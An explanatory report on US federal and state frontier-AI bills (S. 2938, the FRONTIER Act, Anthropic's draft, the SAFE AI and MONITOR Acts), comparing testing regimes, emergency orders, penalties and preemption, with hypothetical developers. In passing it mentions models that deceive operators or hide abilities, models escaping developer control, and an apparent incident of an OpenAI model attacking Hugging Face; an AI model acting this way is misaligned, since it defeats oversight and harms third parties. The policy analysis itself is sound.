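The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would give the Energy Department, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to start a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote to Meta in 2023, introduced the bill in September 2025, two years after they proposed a framework for licensing AI developers.

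Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The duty would begin when a company started a large enough training run and would cover both open-weight and hosted releases.

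The department would run classified tests, attack the safeguards at least as hard as real attackers do, and arrange evaluations by outsiders. It would look beyond catastrophic risk, since the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the job market, and models that deceive their operators or hide their abilities.

The bill bans release by a developer that stays out of the program or withholds material, but it sets no score that a model has to reach. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could hand over all the material and still release its model Heron after it failed every test. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill's requirements when it described a system in which a model could not go on sale until it met safety criteria.

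The senators wanted to collect evidence first and write permanent rules later. One aim of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is to ensure that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results.

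The department would also have to prepare for artificial superintelligence, and it could consider nationalization as one option. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, praised the senators for taking the subject seriously. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it and does not seem to have moved since.

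### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects including fraud, AI education and mass layoffs. According to a CQ Roll Call story on ArcaMax, the draft's rules on frontier models applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and would require them to publish safety frameworks.

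The draft would also have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a basis in law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that federal testing of models would have stayed voluntary. Private organizations licensed by CAISI would have audited developers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

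Much of the criticism was about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The clause covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the preemption clause.

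Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan turned its core into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on July 23 with four other members, two from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, lists the main changes from the draft as three tiers of developers, an emergency power to stop a model, and narrower preemption.

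Every developer in these tiers has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by release day; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire a yearly compliance auditor, and report on risks from internal use |
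| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether its protections are good enough |

The bill's spending test covers some well-funded startups with few customers that the state laws miss. A startup that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need a safety framework, but it would not need one if it had earned $40 million.

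### What the July bill adds to the state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its language from the states but goes further on several points. California, New York and Illinois let developers decide how strict their frameworks are. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The bill lists the subjects the requirements must cover but lets the Under Secretary decide how strict they are.

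A private body licensed by the Under Secretary, called an independent verification organization (IVO), would assess whether the largest developers' protections achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An Illinois auditor checks whether Larkfield followed its own rules, but an IVO would also have to judge whether those rules were good enough.

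This definition at least gives the assessor a question to answer, though no one can yet answer it precisely. It also lets large benefits justify a large risk. If a developer could plausibly claim that its model would cure several diseases, an IVO might have to accept a danger it would reject in a model that only wrote advertisements.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether the fixes are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted copy. None of these steps would have to happen before a model is released, and the IVO could not veto a release.

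The bill also defines a serious incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, and any unauthorized access to its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough about it. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued about the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

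The Under Secretary may raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but developers would not have to wait for approval. The Secretary could issue such an order in two stages. It could cover training and internal use as well as release, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model.

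The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary decision that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, which must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must present the evidence and justify the order.

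A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, a court can lift a provisional order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

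That would leave a company without ordinary access to a court for up to 45 days. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days in June, so under this procedure they could have ended before any judge ruled on them. But Anthropic would have received in writing the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days.

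The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would end only some of the improvisation of 2026, because officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. The clause would also do little about informal requests. It makes unauthorized actions unenforceable, but the request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 was never enforceable.

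The table compares the two bills introduced before the fall.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any with a model above 10^26 operations | The same, with more duties for bigger spenders |
| Who tests | The Energy Department and outside evaluators | The developer; an IVO assesses the largest ones |
| When | The developer must be taking part before release | Model report by release day; IVO reports at least every six months |
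| Standard applied | None at first; the department would recommend some | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Power to block | Bans release by developers that don't comply | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Appeal | No special procedure | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
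| State laws | Left alone | No state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk |

### Which state laws would fall?

The sponsors argue for preemption on the grounds that uniform national standards would spare developers from differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, covering only outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. But it has no end date, whereas the June clause would have lasted three years.

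The wording leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override existing state laws. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would override new state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which states had already passed. "New" could mean later than the federal law or additional to it, so a court might have to decide.

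Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a sensible test in response to the June draft: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July bill comes close to meeting that test for catastrophic risk. It would require nearly everything the three states do, and it would add IVOs, emergency orders and penalties that grow every day. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the reporting rules, but they would have to stand aside if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

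The states' main loss would be the power to pass stricter rules later. If the Under Secretary set weak minimum requirements, California could not respond with stronger ones. There would also be an immediate gap, because the federal duty to have a safety framework would begin a year after the law passed, and the bill does not clearly keep state rules in force until then.

States could still apply laws to protect minors and general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI is based on general laws, so it would probably survive. But OpenAI would have a new defense if the state used a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

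### The failed Senate talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar over a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

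A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It could cover conduct that no specific rule mentions, such as running a hacking test in a poorly isolated environment. Like the general laws behind California's suit, it would give developers little guidance in advance. The talks stalled in September.

Cruz also blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and legally required companies to give its reviewers access to new models 45 days before release. The White House's June order provides for government access 30 days before release, but companies can decline to give it.

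### A release on May 1

Suppose a company called Marlow, much bigger than Larkfield, has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained a model called Osprey using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it on May 1.

Under the 45-day rule, reviewers would need access by March 17, which is 15 days before April 1 and 45 days before May 1. That would give them more than three times the 10 business days METR got with Mythos 5.1. But Marlow would probably still be training Osprey's refusals and adjusting its filters in April, so the reviewers could judge a different version from the one the public gets, unless Marlow froze the model or kept sending them updates.

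S. 2938 sets no fixed number of days. Osprey is clearly covered because it is at three times the computing threshold, so Marlow would have had to join the Energy Department's program when training began. Marlow would also have to supply the weights, code and training data on request. If it did, it could release Osprey on May 1 even if the department was still testing the model.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, Marlow is above both limits for a very large developer. By May 1 it would need:

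- a published safety framework that meets the federal minimum requirements;
- a current registration with the Commerce Department;
- an auditor to check each year that it follows the framework;
- an IVO with access to its staff, systems and unredacted records;
- a public report on Osprey that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

Marlow would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The IVO's latest report could be almost six months old on release day and might not mention Osprey. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment but would not have to.

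These duties would take effect gradually. If the FRONTIER Act became law on July 1, 2027, Marlow would need to publish the report on Osprey right away, but the framework, registration and auditor would not be due until July 1, 2028. Rules for licensing IVOs would be due in late December 2027, and Marlow would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first suitable one was licensed. Even if that license came in January 2028, Marlow could release Osprey on May 1, 2028, with neither a framework nor an IVO. In that case, a release in May 2029 would come under every rule in the list.

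Now suppose Marlow breaks one of these rules for 30 days.

| Breach | Penalty per day | Penalty for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing Osprey without joining the program (S. 2938) | At least $1 million | At least $30 million |
| Releasing Osprey without the public report (FRONTIER Act) | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million |
| Operating without a current registration (FRONTIER Act) | $10,000 | $300,000 |
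| Keeping Osprey available despite an emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | Up to $10 million | Up to $300 million |

The first $30 million figure is a minimum, and the second is a maximum. A court could fine Marlow far less under the FRONTIER Act, or more if Marlow broke several rules. If Marlow had neither the report nor an IVO, the maximum would be $60 million.

Marlow takes in an average of about $5.5 million a day. It could afford a penalty of $1 million a day if Osprey were profitable, although the government could also ask a court to order it to comply. It could not afford $10 million a day for long, and anyone who willfully defied an emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

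For example, the IVO might decide on May 10 that Osprey poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would then have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on May 14, Marlow would have until May 24 to ask for a hearing. A request on the last day would give the Secretary until June 23 to decide. The provisional order would expire by June 28. If the Secretary issued a final order on June 24, Osprey would stay off the market until September 22 unless a court set the order aside or the Secretary lifted it.

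### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

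This list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's, which also covers violent or other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Independent evaluators would periodically examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, as under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register, while an IVO would have to convince the Under Secretary that it was independent and its methods were adequate.

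The procedure for blocking a model also differs. Under Anthropic's version, the government would have to prove the danger to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order first, and the developer has to challenge it afterwards. Anthropic's version protects companies better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it is less suited to a model that is already attacking other computers, unless the court can act within hours.

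Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today, and that passing a weak law could keep Congress from passing a stronger one later. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is convincing. The claim about current law is harder to assess, because officials in June used an export control with a doubtful legal basis, and it is unclear how often they could do that again. Like the draft, the FRONTIER Act limits officials to one procedure, but its procedure is faster.

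Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had advocated since June, which it called "sensible policies". A high bar for blocking models fits the company's call in June for a fair process under a statute, and also serves its commercial interest in selling models. The draft would also override some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

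### The three bills of December

Hashim and colleagues compared the three newest proposals on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
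| Form | A new version of the July bill | Discussion draft | Bill |
| Who tests | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
| Standard applied | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for a license |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by the Secretary of Commerce | Yes; no release without approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

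Trahan's revised bill would no longer preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one, but she says she is still talking with him.

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and the text on December 2, according to Beyer's announcement on Targeted News Service. Under the bill, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use would address METR's objection to relying on tests before public release, but government testers would have the same difficulty as OpenAI containing a model during a test.

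The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If it had been law in July, Hugging Face could presumably have used it to seek damages from OpenAI. Violations would carry civil penalties, and the federal rules would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

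The draft goes further than any other bill before Congress in its power over the speed of AI progress. CAISI could make a developer set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Most of this would start 18 months after the law passed, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. A new testing service does need time to hire people and write standards, but several generations of models would be released in those 18 months.

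Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that a law should require them at every such company. His bill goes further and makes approval a condition of release. On May 1, even with its paperwork complete, Marlow would have to wait for a decision before releasing Osprey.

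Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. It would do that for officials' powers, but it would also bind developers that can now safely refuse an informal request.

Other members have written narrower bills that Congress could pass separately or fold into a larger one. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, much like the shutdown rule in the California bill that Newsom vetoed. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a June bill that would require those developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would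 direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new AI models on their own.

### What could change in January 2027

Members of Congress have introduced S. 2938, H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act, but the Great American AI Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's proposal are only drafts. The difference will soon matter less, because bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to introduce them again in the new Congress. A last-minute vote looks unlikely, since Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

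Democrats will then control Congress and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 has been pending since 2025. Maria Cantwell of Washington, now the committee's top Democrat, is the obvious successor. In October she published principles for AI legislation that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

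Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support even with control of Congress. President Trump could veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His administration has been willing to restrict models, but it promised in its June order not to create a mandatory licensing system, so MONITOR is probably the bill he is least likely to sign.

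Some Republicans are interested in such bills. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who wrote the kill switch bill with Lieu, has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards. But no Republican senator is known to have publicly backed any of the three December proposals.

Preemption could return as part of a compromise. The December sponsors could leave it out because they were stating their goals and did not yet need the votes for final passage. AI companies want one set of rules, and many Republicans have tried to limit state AI laws. Both groups would have less reason to accept federal testing if California and New York could still add their own requirements. Democrats might accept limits on state laws in return for a strong federal regulator. The July FRONTIER Act shows roughly what such a bargain could look like.

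Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by July 2027, most of its rules would not start until January 2029, the month the next president takes office. That president would choose the Secretary of Commerce who decides which models to block.

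## Have the questions in letters become duties in law?

Several of the questions that Blumenthal and Hawley sent Meta in June 2023 now have close counterparts in state law, though there is little evidence that the letter led to them. Legislators mostly required what leading developers had already begun to do. The senators also asked when a company should withhold a model and whether there were safer ways to share one, but no American law does much to answer either question.

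### The 2023 questions and the closest clauses

The questions in the table come from the letter released by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2023). The quoted clauses come from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) unless the table names another law. Bullock considers the transparency provisions of New York and Illinois "substantially identical" to California's, so California's law can represent all three here.

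| Question to Meta, June 2023 | Closest later clause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How did you assess the risks before release? | Summaries of "Assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" | Enacted |
| What keeps people from abusing the model? | "Applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | Enacted |
| What did you do to prevent a leak? | Practices to "secure unreleased model weights" | Enacted, but only for unreleased weights |
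| Whom did you consult, inside and outside Meta? | "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Enacted for outsiders, absent for insiders |
| When should a model stay private? | A review "as part of the decision to deploy"; the SAFE AI Act would add government safety standards | Review enacted, standards proposed |
| Can you publish something like GPT-4's system card? | A report, which can be part of "a system card or model card" | Enacted |
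| Have you changed your policies since the leak? | "a justification for that modification within 30 days" | Enacted |
| Did you train the model on your users' data? | A separate California law: "documentation regarding the data used by the developer to train" | Enacted in part |
| Did you consider safer access, such as an API? | None in SB 53 or S. 2938 | Absent |
| How do you track copies and misuse after release? | None in SB 53, apart from reports of serious incidents | Absent |

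The law matches the letters' question about withholding a model less closely than it seems to, because a California developer can describe its review without naming any result that would keep a model off the market. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer because it bars companies from releasing models that fail their own criteria, but Meta declined to sign it.

### Would SB 53 have covered LLaMA?

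California's SB 53 would almost certainly not have covered LLaMA. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters (another word for weights) and learned from about 1.4 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model took 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly half of 1% of the law's threshold. Legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier might become dangerous too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

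Most of the harms that worried the senators, such as spam and fraud, also fall far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

Even if LLaMA had been much bigger, Meta could have argued that it had not yet deployed the model when the weights leaked. SB 53 doesn't count access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model as deployment, and Meta gave LLaMA to researchers partly so that they could study its faults.

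Blumenthal and Hawley closed that gap in their own bill. Under S. 2938, a developer deploys a model when it gives anyone access "outside the custody of the developer," and the definition expressly includes open-source releases. The LLaMA affair may have influenced this wording, though nothing in the bill confirms it.

### What the two senators did next

In September 2023, three months after the letter, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies that built models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a license from an independent oversight body. To get one, they would have to run programs for risk management, "pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting," according to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by a model could sue. The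 framework also called for a public database of models and incidents.

The senators had asked Meta about risk assessment in their letter, and here they made it a condition of doing business. The letter did not mention licensing. That idea more likely came from their May hearing, where Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency. The letter followed that hearing, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

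Two years later, S. 2938 kept the testing but postponed the licensing, making it one of the subjects on which the Energy Department would give recommendations. The bill dropped the private lawsuits, the public database and the system card. The department would give its test report to the developer, and the bill requires neither to publish it. The "real transparency" promised in the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) meant that developers would have to give information to the department. The senators left their earlier request for a public document out of their own bill, but it became law in California, where Newsom signed SB 53 on the day Hawley introduced S. 2938.

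In September 2026 they sent letters again, this time asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### The Romney group's framework

In April 2024, four other senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a narrower framework that dealt only with extreme risks. According to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, developers of the most advanced models would have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A federal agency or coordinating body would oversee the models' hardware, development and deployment, and regularly review the safeguards.

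The framework matches the dangers that later laws cover more closely than the letter to Meta does. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all four of the framework's threats and adds a model's escape from human control. But California probably didn't get them from the framework. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 two months earlier, and that bill already addressed weapons and cyberattacks.

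Federal oversight of hardware has fared worse. S. 2938 would reduce it to a requirement that the Energy Department outline proposals for monitoring how companies use AI chips and cloud computing.

### Where California got its clauses

The letter to Meta does not appear to have shaped SB 53. In its findings, the legislature mentions a California expert report, hearings in Sacramento and the companies' own practices, but no letter from Congress.

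As far as the documents show, the vetoed bill SB 1047 contributed more to the eventual law, SB 53, than the letter did. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the new bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and called it much narrower than SB 1047.

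Lawmakers also had other legislation to draw on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 mirrors the bill New York's legislature had already approved. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the EU's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation.

The companies are the most likely source of the law's core. SB 53's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The bill's wording also moved closer to the companies' own. An earlier version, shown in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a "safety and security protocol" describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail." The final law requires a "frontier AI framework" that describes how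 the developer "approaches" each subject. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already called their documents frameworks.

Even the idea of a system card came from industry. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the senators asked Meta to do something similar.

### The Seoul commitments

The pledge that 16 developers signed in Seoul in May 2024 looks like an early version of SB 53's requirements. The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised to publish a framework covering all this, along with how they planned to stay below the thresholds and what part outsiders played. SB 53 requires a developer to cover thresholds, mitigations, the release decision and third parties, in that order.

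The largest difference concerns release. In Seoul, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds. California's legislators left out that promise, which would have restricted companies the most, and instead required them to describe a review.

The Seoul pledge's influence is hard to separate from that of the companies' frameworks, because the pledge built on those Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023. Its own contribution was probably to spread the practice. Meta signed it, and in February 2025 published a framework that described when it would hold a model back. This roughly answered the senators' sixth question, 20 months late, though no statute required it. The pledge had a deadline that month, which explains the timing much better than the senators' letter does.

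In the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer suggests that a letter could also work through the "politics of intimidation," in which officials push a company to reconsider by sending it a "nasty gram." If that was the aim, the letter failed on the main point, because six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights and allowed commercial use.

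### Mythos and the incidents of 2026

At least one sponsor of the federal bills has given a reason. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Congress must act now on AI*, Representative Lori Trahan noted that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful models, and wrote, "After Mythos, I went to work trying to change that." She then began negotiating with Jay Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to Bullock.

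Mythos explains why Congresswoman Lori Trahan acted when she did, but the text of the June draft drew on state laws. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as raising leading state laws to national standards, and Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

Trahan's case is also one of the better examples of a question in a letter leading to legislation. In August 2024, she and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI whether a federal institute could delay or halt a release. In July 2026, she introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. But the June draft did not include that power, and between the draft and the bill's introduction, the government used an export control to pull Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. That action is a more immediate cause than a letter sent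 two years earlier, though the letter shows that Trahan was interested in the question before Mythos.

Adam Schiff's record is similar. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration for its "public process and standards" for restricting models. Four months later, in December, Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would write a licensing process into law. The bill's purpose matches the letter's complaint, but the administration's improvised restrictions could have prompted both.

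The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have advanced existing ideas more often than they produced new ones. Members of Congress introduced the kill switch bill in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. That is very little time to draft a bill from scratch, and California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 two years before. Blumenthal and Hawley cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in support of a bill they had written about 10 months before the attack.

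Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. His resignation largely motivated the Senate talks among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, according to sources cited by LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The talks stalled within weeks.

### Demands that led nowhere

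Congress never enacted the 2023 licensing plan or the Romney group's framework. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 AI bills in the last Congress, none of which became law. A history traced backward from SB 53 would miss these failures and make lawmakers look more successful than they were.

The July 2024 letter to OpenAI had mixed results. The five senators wanted a commitment to federal testing before release and got a voluntary arrangement, which no federal law has since made compulsory. They also objected to contracts that discouraged former employees from criticizing the company. SB 53 now bars a developer from using any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" to stop the employees it covers from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. This clause matches the senators' objection, but employees had complained publicly before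 the senators wrote, so their complaints could account for both the letter and the clause.

In September 2026, the leaders of Congress received several requests, including Blumenthal and Hawley's letter and a bipartisan appeal announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and none of the bills has passed since.

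Legislators have also kept making requests after passing laws. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on September 4, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact. All three states had already enacted frontier AI laws. Twenty-five days later, six companies signed an accord with the White House instead.

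### How well a letter predicts a law

Eight of the ten questions in the table now have at least a partial counterpart in enacted law, but that count overstates how closely the letters anticipated the law. Blumenthal and Hawley asked about nearly everything a developer might do around a release, so almost any later law would have matched some of their questions. They also did not ask about much of what SB 53 contains, including the reporting of serious incidents to the state, whistleblower protections and assessments of internal use.

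A letter is most useful for predicting which subjects a disclosure law will cover, especially subjects that a leading company already publishes something about. System cards and risk assessments fit this pattern, but whistleblower protection and Illinois's mandatory audits don't, so this is a tendency at most.

The senators' letter to Meta is a poor guide to which models and harms the law will cover. It was about fraud committed with a fairly small open model, while legislators have written laws about mass casualties from very large ones. The letter is an even poorer guide to whether laws will control release, because governors and legislators have repeatedly removed the strictest provisions. It also doesn't help predict when laws will pass. California's governor signed SB 53 almost 28 months after the letter, by which time Meta had released several more generations of the model.

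In August 2026, House members asked OpenAI about monitoring unreleased models. If the pattern holds, such monitoring has a fair chance of becoming a legal requirement, because OpenAI itself has asked California to require it. The members' demand that the company publish its logs is much less likely to become law, since no major developer does that routinely.

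## Who should test a model, and should they be able to stop its release?

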